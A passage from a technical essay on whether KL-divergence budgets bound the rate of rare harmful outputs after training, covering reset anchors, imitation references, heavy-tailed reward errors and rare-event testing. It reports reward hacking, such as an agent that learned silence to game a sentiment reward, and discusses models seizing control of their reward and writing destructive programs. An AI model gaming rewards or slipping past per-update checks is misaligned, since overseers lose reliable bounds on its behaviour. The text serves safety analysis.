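where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly each direction of change affects the outputs on those prompts. Training can move the weights a long way in directions that F barely registers, at almost no cost in KL, even if the same movement alters the answers to other prompts. Latif and colleagues' own method penalises movement in all directions equally. That removes the dependence on the training prompts but gives no KL figure to put into a bound.

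The results contain weak evidence of such a side effect. After the GRPO training, the model solved 88.0 per cent of the problems in a mathematics benchmark, down from 93.0 per cent, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.052 in a paired test). If the drop is real, it required at least 0.016 nats on those problems, over eight times the highest value in the log. Response length alone could explain this discrepancy, so the result does not show that the change of prompts caused it. It does show that the logged figure is a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere.

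### Anchors that move

A model that keeps learning goes through many updates. If the developers measure each one against the original reference model and keep the total within 0.01 nats, the event stays below 0.079 per cent however many updates they make. If they measure each update against the model just before it, the limit starts again from wherever the last update ended:

| Updates, each within 0.01 nats of the previous model | Largest q | KL divergence from the original model (nats) |
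|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.079% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.11 |
| 3 | 2.3% | 0.36 |
| 10 | 35% | 6.6 |

By the thirteenth update, the harmful output can be more likely than not. Each update has a KL of 0.01 nats, so someone who checks only individual updates would notice nothing unusual.

KL divergences do not add up across updates. Three updates of 0.01 nats each lead to a divergence of 0.36 nats from the starting distribution, not 0.03, and a single update of 0.03 nats could have raised the event's probability to only 0.22 per cent. The first update raises the probability from one in a billion to 0.079 per cent. The next update is measured from 0.079 per cent, so the same 0.01 nats can multiply the probability by nine. A cap on the largest probability ratio does not accelerate the rise in this way, because it allows the same factor at every update.

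A reported KL figure may be measured against any of several reference models. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model but can be an earlier checkpoint from the same reinforcement learning run. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the original GRPO compares the model with a reference such as the checkpoint before reinforcement learning, while iterative variants can use the current policy. The paper's own experiments train from scratch and have no earlier model, so they use the snapshot that generated the latest data.

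Developers have good reasons to change the reference model during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that over a long training run the KL term can come to dominate the objective, until the model hardly changes any more. Its remedy is to periodically replace the reference model with a recent snapshot of the model in training. The model can then keep improving, but the penalty no longer measures its distance from the model the developers started with.

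*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a way to calculate the effect of resetting the anchor when developers use a penalty instead of a cap. If training converges in every round and the anchor is reset after each one, the best policy in round i is the same as the best policy with the original anchor and a penalty weight of β/i. Each reset therefore weakens the effective penalty, even though β stays the same. Suppose the reward model overrates the harmful output by 5β. One round multiplies its odds by e⁵, about 148, which raises a probability of one in a billion to about one in seven million. After four rounds, the factor is e²⁰ and the probability is 33 per cent.

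In that paper's experiments, resets still worked better than a fixed anchor with a falling penalty. The paper's explanation is that each reset keeps the model near a region where the reward model had proved reliable, which the falling penalty does not ensure. So a moving anchor may well reduce the exploitation of reward errors that show up in ordinary use, but it does not bound rare events relative to the original model.

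Liu and colleagues record the safety circuit's activations once, before training begins, and use them as a fixed anchor. They extended one run to 5,000 steps, ten times the usual length. The model still refused 95.8 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 61.2 per cent without the anchor, and its average score on capability tests was less than half a point lower. A model can evidently still learn when a small part of it is tied to a fixed anchor. The same may not hold for a cap of 0.01 nats on whole outputs, because that restricts everything the model writes.

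### When the reference is only an imitation

A KL budget keeps the updated model close to its reference model, but the developers may trust something else, such as the people whose behaviour the reference model learned to imitate. The updated model can be far from those people even if it is close to the reference model and the reference model is close to them. The triangle inequality prevents this for ordinary distances, but KL divergence does not obey it, and Cohen and colleagues' Proposition 1 shows that the inequality can fail completely.

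The proof needs only one action, which an agent either takes or does not take. Let the trusted policy never take it. Let the imitation take it with a probability of ε/2, which is 0.5 per cent for ε = 0.01, and let the updated model be identical to the imitation. Then

- the KL divergence of the trusted policy from the imitation is −ln(0.995), or about 0.005 nats;
- the KL divergence of the updated model from the imitation is zero;
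- the KL divergence of the updated model from the trusted policy is infinite, because it sometimes does what the trusted policy never does.

Both of the small figures are within 0.01 nats, and the same construction works for any positive ε, however small.

The problem is the direction of the first divergence, which averages over the trusted policy's behaviour, just as D(ref‖new) averages over the reference model's. Cohen and colleagues note that imitation training typically makes only this divergence small, because the training data contain examples of what trusted people did but none of what they would never do.

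The same problem arises when the trusted people's probability of taking the harmful action is tiny but not zero. Suppose they would take it once in a billion times. An imitation within 0.01 nats of them, in the direction that training controls, could take it 1.0 per cent of the time. An updated model within 0.01 nats of the imitation, in the protective direction, could then take it 2.7 per cent of the time. The second limit is met, but it is measured from the imitation's 1.0 per cent rather than the trusted people's one in a billion.

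Developers who trust the reference model because they have tested it or used it for a long time do not face this gap, but they have to check that the model they tested is the one in the KL formula. If they tested a released model but anchor training to an earlier checkpoint, small KL divergences of the released and updated models from that checkpoint do not show that the two models are close to each other.

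### What a report would have to state

The 0.079 per cent limit applies only if a developer can state something like this: "On every prompt, D(new‖ref) over complete responses is at most 0.01 nats at the sampling settings we use in deployment. The reference is the model that passed our safety tests, and we have kept the same reference through every update since. On each of these prompts, the reference produces the event at most once in a billion uses." If the developer can vouch only for the average over prompts, it should say which prompts and system prompts the average includes, and the limit then applies only to the overall rate on prompts like those.

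Pinsker's inequality limits the increase in any event's probability to 7.1 percentage points, even if a report omits p and the direction of the KL divergence. This limit applies only if the KL figure is measured over complete responses, on the relevant prompts, and against the right reference model.

Developers can provide much of this information with little effort. They can sum the log-probabilities over a response instead of averaging them, and keep the original model's weights to compare with after each update. But they can't feasibly check every prompt or rule out a rare change from a modest sample. A guarantee that covers all prompts and rare changes requires a procedure that enforces the limit on each response as the model writes it, as *Anchored Decoding* does with its running token budget.

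## Whether training approaches the worst case

Training reaches the limit of 0.079 per cent only if it uses the full 0.01 nats of allowed KL divergence to make the harmful event more likely. How far the true q falls below this limit depends on what the reward favours and on whether harmful outputs ever come up during training.

### What penalised training converges to

When developers maximise average reward minus β times D(new‖ref), there is an exact best policy:

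new(y) = ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward for output y and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the tilted distribution from the proof of the logarithmic bound, with f equal to r/β. Putting that f into the identity from the proof gives

average reward − β D(new‖ref) = β ln Z − β D(new‖tilt).

The updated model affects only the last term, which is zero when the updated model is the tilted distribution and lowers the total otherwise.

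Suppose that only harmful outputs receive a reward, R. The best policy then multiplies the odds of A by e^(R/β) and leaves the relative probabilities within the harmful and harmless groups unchanged, so it is exactly a worst-case model. At 0.01 nats, R/β is 13.6, so raising the probability of A to 0.079 per cent requires a reward of 13.6β, or 1.36 if β is 0.1.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the same exponential form for training under a hard KL cap, except that the cap determines β. Training can therefore approach the worst case without a large reward. If only A is rewarded, even a reward of 0.001 makes it optimal to use all the KL divergence the cap allows to make A more likely, because no other output is rewarded.

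### How large the reward error has to be

Ordinary outputs usually differ in reward too, and making the better ones more probable also uses up KL. Suppose the rewards of the reference model's outputs follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best policy moves the whole curve up by σ²/β and uses σ²/(2β²) nats of KL, so 0.01 nats moves it up by 0.14σ. Suppose also that the harmful outputs are the highest-scoring billionth, which begins 6σ above the average and is the position on the curve where q rises most.

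| KL divergence used (nats) | q if rewards follow a bell curve | Exact maximum of q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.4 in a billion | 0.079% |
| 0.1 | 14 in a billion | 0.68% |
| 1 | 2.3 in a million | 5.9% |
| 10 | 6.4% | 51.6% |

At 0.01 nats, the event's probability only slightly more than doubles, even though the reward favours it as strongly as a bell curve permits. Harmful outputs would have to score about 130 standard deviations above the average to account for half of the 0.01 nats. A tight budget therefore protects far better than the worst-case bound implies, as long as the reward has no extreme outliers. At 10 nats, outliers matter much less, because q reaches several per cent without them.

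A reward with a fixed range also helps, because under the best policy no output can become more than e^(range/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model. Many coding tasks give a reward of 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. If half of the reference model's programs pass, the best policy at 0.01 nats makes each passing program 1.14 times as likely, whether or not it also deletes the user's backups. The dangerous case is a task whose faulty tests accept only the destructive program, so that only A gets the reward. With β = 0.05, A's advantage is 20β, which again gives it a probability of 33 per cent.

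### Heavy-tailed reward errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards with extreme outliers. It treats the measured reward as the true usefulness of an output plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. The paper's first theorem states that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any positive KL budget and any target, some distribution stays within the budget and has an average reward above the target.

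The proof compares the reward gained from outliers with the KL divergence they add. Giving probability q to outputs with rewards above t adds at least about qt to the average reward. It adds about q log(1/p) to the KL divergence, where p is the original probability of those outputs. If the tail is exponential, log(1/p) grows in proportion to t, so the gain per nat stays the same as t increases. With a heavier tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, and the gain per nat has no upper limit.

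Suppose that, under the reference model, the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1. The average reward is then 2. The best one-in-a-billion outputs all score above 31,600 and average about 63,000. A KL divergence of 0.01 nats allows the optimiser to raise their total probability to 0.079 per cent, which raises the average reward to about 52. With the same divergence, the best one-in-a-trillion outputs can reach only 0.052 per cent, but their scores are so much higher that the average reward rises to about 1,000. If the optimiser instead favours the best 10⁻¹⁸ of outputs, the average reward rises to about 600,000. Under such a reward, the optimiser gains more by using the allowed divergence on rarer outputs.

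Kwa and his co-authors call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that the reward can grow without limit while true usefulness ends up no better than the reference model's. It doesn't mean that the overrated outputs do great harm, which depends on what they contain. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome of penalised training depends on how the training runs, and that reward and KL will more likely both grow large. They think trouble is more likely when developers cap KL or steer it to a fixed value.

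"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that for light-tailed rewards, unlike heavy-tailed ones, a limit on KL also limits the average reward, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the KL does. If the error in the reward is also independent of true usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty enough can make the model arbitrarily useful. The paper acknowledges that independence seems to fail in practice.

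They then examined the tails of the reward distributions for two reward models of the time, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's rewards for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's rewards did too, but it was unclear whether Starling's did. The researchers also searched for the token sequences that Starling would reward most. The best one they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. Producing it 1 per cent of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, but would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats because the sequence was so improbable.

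The sample of 16,000 is fair evidence that the two reward models had no enormous outliers in ordinary text. It is weaker evidence about one-in-a-billion events, because a sample that size seldom contains anything much rarer than one in 16,000. The search found far less likely outputs. Its best sequence had a log-probability of about −1,340, compared with −20.7 for a one-in-a-billion output. Neither test covers the range in between, where a plausible but harmful program would fall.

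Zhang and colleagues then ran a training experiment. They too describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they made the tails heavy by raising each score to a power while keeping its sign. The eighth power turns a score of 3 into 6,561 and a score of 0.5 into 0.004, but keeps the outputs in the same order. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on such rewards for up to 1,500 steps and judged it with a stronger reward model that they never used in training.

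Under a KL penalty, the training reward kept rising as the KL divergence grew, while the stronger model's score rose at first and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the stronger model's score rose and then levelled off. Part of that stability may come from a heavier penalty. Zhang and colleagues used the same β throughout, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence. They measured average quality, not the rate of any rare harm, so the result supports the mechanism but doesn't show how often it produces a harmful output.

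They also tested a less artificial source of outliers, an attack called TOMPA. It searches directly for token sequences that a reward model overrates, and finds nonsense text with abnormally high scores. They report that higher-order Rényi penalties again kept the training reward more in line with the outside judgement than KL did. So a reward model can look light-tailed on ordinary text and still have outliers elsewhere, which an optimiser may reach.

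### Rare behaviour in new situations

A reward can also favour a behaviour that was more probable under the reference model than its developers thought. Cohen and colleagues argued in 2024 that this will happen whenever the reference model imitates people and is in a situation those people never faced.

Their Theorem 1 concerns an idealised imitator that assigns a starting weight to every computable hypothesis about how the trusted people behave. The weight is 2^(−length), where length is the number of bits in the shortest program for the hypothesis, and the imitator updates the weights as it observes more of the people's actions. For any hypothesis that fits the data well, there is another that predicts the same actions until some event E first happens, and then predicts actions that earn nearly the highest possible reward.

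The second program is Δ bits longer because it must also describe E, the reward and a search for good actions. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first. Until E happens, both programs predict the same actions, so data doesn't change the ratio of their weights. When E happens, the imitator still gives the reward-seeking policy a weight of at least about 2^(−Δ), so an agent can switch entirely to that policy with a KL divergence of about Δ bits. If Δ is 30, the weight is about one in a billion and the KL divergence is about 20.8 nats.

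More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions no matter how large the training set is.

In the running example, the theorem gives a lower bound on p. Developers may believe that their reference model would almost never seize control of its own reward, because the people it imitates never would, but in a new situation p may be at least 2^(−Δ). The theorem doesn't weaken the KL limit for a given p. If Δ is 30 and p equals the lower bound, a budget of 0.01 nats still lets the agent follow the reward-seeking policy at most 0.079 per cent of the time. The imitator is also impossible to build, which Cohen and colleagues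 name as the main limitation of their negative results.

They therefore ran an experiment with a real model, Mixtral-8x7B, one of the stronger open models of the time. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation with a student, and unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent's reward was a small sentiment classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's replies were. The reference model was also Mixtral, and the KL budget was 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation.

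With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored each of its empty replies at a neutral 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. Most of the KL came from the first few turns, after which Mixtral itself predicted that the silence would continue. With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time, but it still used nearly its whole budget trying. A separate language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared transcripts and preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat agent in 85 per cent of pairs and to the 20-nat agent in 89 per cent.

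When the conversation was made longer without raising the total KL budget, empty turns were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, since the agent had to use part of the budget on the switch only once.

The agent put nearly all its budget into one simple behaviour that its reference model seldom showed, as the worst case requires. But the behaviour was merely rude, and the budgets were at least 10 nats, a thousand times larger than 0.01 nats. A budget of 10 nats can make a behaviour certain if it originally appeared in one in 22,000 conversations, while 0.01 nats can raise its frequency to at most 0.3 per cent.

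### When an update has nothing to do with the harm

For anyone who finds the worst case too pessimistic, the exponential formula supplies the argument. Adding up the new probabilities of all harmful outputs gives

q = p × (average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's harmful outputs) / (average of e^(r/β) over all its outputs).

If harmful outputs earn the same mix of rewards as everything else, the two averages are equal and q equals p, however large the KL divergence from training. If harmful outputs earn lower rewards, q falls below p. The worst case requires a reward model that gives higher rewards to outputs in A and nearly equal rewards to all other outputs.

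Training also has to sample the harmful output before it can reinforce it. A reinforcement learning run that samples ten million outputs has about a 1 per cent chance of drawing a one-in-a-billion event at least once. The formula gives the result of perfect optimisation, and a real run may stop long before reaching it. Rarity is less of an obstacle when training can build up the behaviour in steps. Cohen's agent didn't need to sample a whole silent conversation by chance, because a single empty turn is much more likely and probably earned some reward by itself.

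An update can also be related to the harm without anyone intending it. Several studies have found that fine-tuning on harmless data can increase harmful behaviour. *DataShield* (2026) ranked harmless training examples by how much they seemed likely to weaken safety, then fine-tuned on either the top or the bottom thousand. The top thousand contained nothing openly malicious, yet the resulting model gave harmful answers across many categories. After training on the bottom thousand, the KL divergence from the original model stayed minimal on a set of harmful prompts.

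*SafeCOMM* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on telecommunications data also weakened safety, even though the subject is far removed from ordinary safety training. On harmful telecom prompts, the fine-tuned models differed from their *unaligned* base versions mainly in the first few tokens and closely resembled them after that. The low KL divergence was a bad sign here because the comparison was with a model that had never had safety training.

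The loss of safety seems to depend on how new the training content is to the model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) separates the effect of the content from that of the training process by fine-tuning a model on its own answers to the same questions. Safety improved slightly after one pass through the data and ended slightly worse than at the start, but the decline was far smaller than with new answers. This fits the formula, since training a model to imitate its own outputs should do little to change their proportions.

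These studies concern harms common enough to show up on a benchmark, and it is uncertain whether their results extend to one-in-a-billion events. Goel and colleagues measured a rise in attack success from below 9 to about 97 per cent, which multiplies the odds by at least 330. If the odds of a one-in-a-billion event rose by the same factor, q would be about one in three million, still far below 0.079 per cent.

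Rare harms need not become more or less likely in proportion to common ones, though. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the model under test. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated chance of 5 in a trillion of answering harmfully when asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. For a version that asked for "ways to belittle someone", the estimate was 0.15 per cent, about 300 million times higher. The example suggests that very small probabilities can be much less stable than large ones, although rewording a prompt differs from updating a model's weights, and no feasible amount of plain sampling could confirm the smaller estimate.

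### Measuring the rate directly

Developers can avoid the argument about training by testing the updated model. If its true rate is q, the chance that n independent outputs contain no harmful one is (1−q)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for q gives the 95 per cent upper limit after a clean test:

q ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For a limit of one in a billion, this gives the three billion clean outputs mentioned at the start, or three trillion tokens at 1,000 tokens each. Estimating the rate takes more samples than bounding it. To estimate a rate of one in a billion to within about 10 per cent, a tester needs roughly 100 harmful outputs and therefore roughly 100 billion samples.

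The worst-case limit is much easier to match by testing. After 3,800 clean outputs, the test alone supports q ≤ 0.079 per cent, without a KL budget or any assumption about p. After three million, it supports a limit of one in a million, nearly 800 times lower. For a harm that testers can recognise, on prompts they can sample, a moderate test is therefore more informative than the KL bound at 0.01 nats. The bound is still useful for harms that nobody thought to test for.

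Much safety testing draws only one or a few answers per prompt. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next token. With 10,000 random samples per request, it answered 74 per cent of them harmfully at least once. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why rare failures matter with the reported figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, an event that occurs once in a billion messages would happen two or three times a day.

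The judge that sorts harmful from harmless outputs also limits what a test can show. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless output in a million would raise about 3,000 false alarms in three billion outputs, which people could still check by hand. Missed cases are harder to handle. If the judge recognises only half of the harmful outputs, a test that finds none needs twice as many samples to set the same upper limit on their rate, and the testers may not know this.

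### Estimating rare rates from fewer outputs

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples with importance sampling. They build an unsafe version of the model under test, draw outputs from that, and correct for the difference. Each harmful output counts as

(its probability under the model under test) / (its probability under the unsafe version),

each harmless one counts as zero, and the average over all the outputs is the estimate. On average it equals the true rate, provided that the unsafe version can produce every harmful output the tested model can.

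Suppose the unsafe version of the coding model writes a destructive program half the time, and its destructive programs occur in the same proportions relative to each other as the tested model's. If the tested model's true rate is one in a billion, each destructive program gets a weight of two in a billion. A thousand outputs then estimate the true rate to within about 3 per cent. Direct sampling would need a trillion outputs to be as precise.

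Real unsafe versions are less well matched. To make one, the researchers use activation steering. They average the model's internal activations on harmful and on harmless examples, then add the difference between the averages to the activations while the model writes. Steering too strongly makes the model write unlike the original, so that a few outputs with huge ratios dominate the average. To limit this, they mix the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, or have the original model take over after the first few tokens. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the best settings.

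With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates mostly agreed with direct sampling with 10,000, and the researchers report an overall saving of 10- to 20-fold. The comparison can test the method only on requests where the 10,000 samples included a harmful output, and the researchers left out the others. For probabilities below about one in 10,000, the accuracy of the estimates depends on the theory and on the quality of the unsafe version.

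Liu, Didier and their co-authors tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, using one request from each of three categories. With about 1,000 samples, its estimates were off by 31 to 129 per cent, measured against 10,000 direct samples. Their own competing method was off by 14 to 26 per cent. They ran the comparison themselves, with only five repetitions, and the true rates were between 0.25 and 3.8 per cent, so it provides little evidence about very rare events.

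Their alternative, weighted ensemble sampling, comes from physics simulations and needs no unsafe version of the model. The model under test writes many answers in parallel and pauses at set points. At each pause, the algorithm sorts the unfinished answers into groups, copies answers in groups that have few and drops some from groups that have many. Each answer has a weight, which is divided among its copies, so a group that represents 0.1 per cent of all outputs can contain 100 answers with a weight of 0.001 per cent each. The estimate is the total weight of the finished answers that are harmful. Liu and colleagues prove that it is correct on average however the answers are grouped.

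The grouping does determine how much the estimate varies. In tests on a small story-writing model, for an event with a probability of about one in 80,000, random groups gave an estimate of zero in 91 per cent of runs. The best groups, which used the model's internal activations early in the text and a toxicity score later, were about twice as efficient as direct sampling, but the typical error of a single run was still larger than the event's probability. The method depends on unfinished answers giving some sign of what is coming, so grouping by earlier lines will not help much if a program looks ordinary until the line that deletes the backups.

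*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) claims a far larger improvement over direct sampling, a factor of 100 million. Its method samples from an exponentially reweighted version of the model by repeatedly proposing a change to a text and accepting or rejecting the change. The reweighted distribution has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty. The paper's worked example is how complicated a text is to read, which varies by degrees, so each small change can bring the text closer to the target. If a harm is either present or absent, the sampler can't detect this kind of gradual progress unless someone first builds a graded score for the harm.

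Testers can also use extrapolation to estimate how often a model complies with a harmful request. They blend the model's logits, the scores it gives each possible next token, with those of a variant modified to remove its refusals, and measure the compliance rate of several blends. They find that the logarithm of the rate falls roughly in a straight line as the original model's share grows, and extend that line to the unblended original to estimate its rate.

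The test of this method used Qwen 3 4B and requests that the model had never complied with in 100 attempts. The task was to identify which of these it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Extrapolation did this as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer outputs. This shows that it ranks requests well, but not that its estimates are accurate. The straight line is an observation with no theory behind it, and a one-in-a-billion event is about four orders of magnitude rarer than the test's threshold of one in 100,000. Even if the 30-fold saving held for such events, the method would still need 100 million outputs.

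Critics of the method point out that the unsafe variant may fail in a different way from the original. Suppose the original coding model overwrites the backups ten times in a million and wipes the whole disk once in a million, while the variant nearly always wipes the disk. The line then reflects only the disk-wiping programs and gives a rate of one in a million, when the true rate of destruction is eleven in a million. Importance sampling is correct on average, but in practice it has the same weakness, because a sample of 1,000 that contains no overwriting programs leaves them out of the estimate.

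Removing refusals from the coding model would probably not produce a suitable variant, because the destructive program is a response to an innocent request, which the model has no reason to refuse. The developers would have to collect examples of such programs and steer or train a version to write them without being asked, which they can do only for harms they have already thought of.
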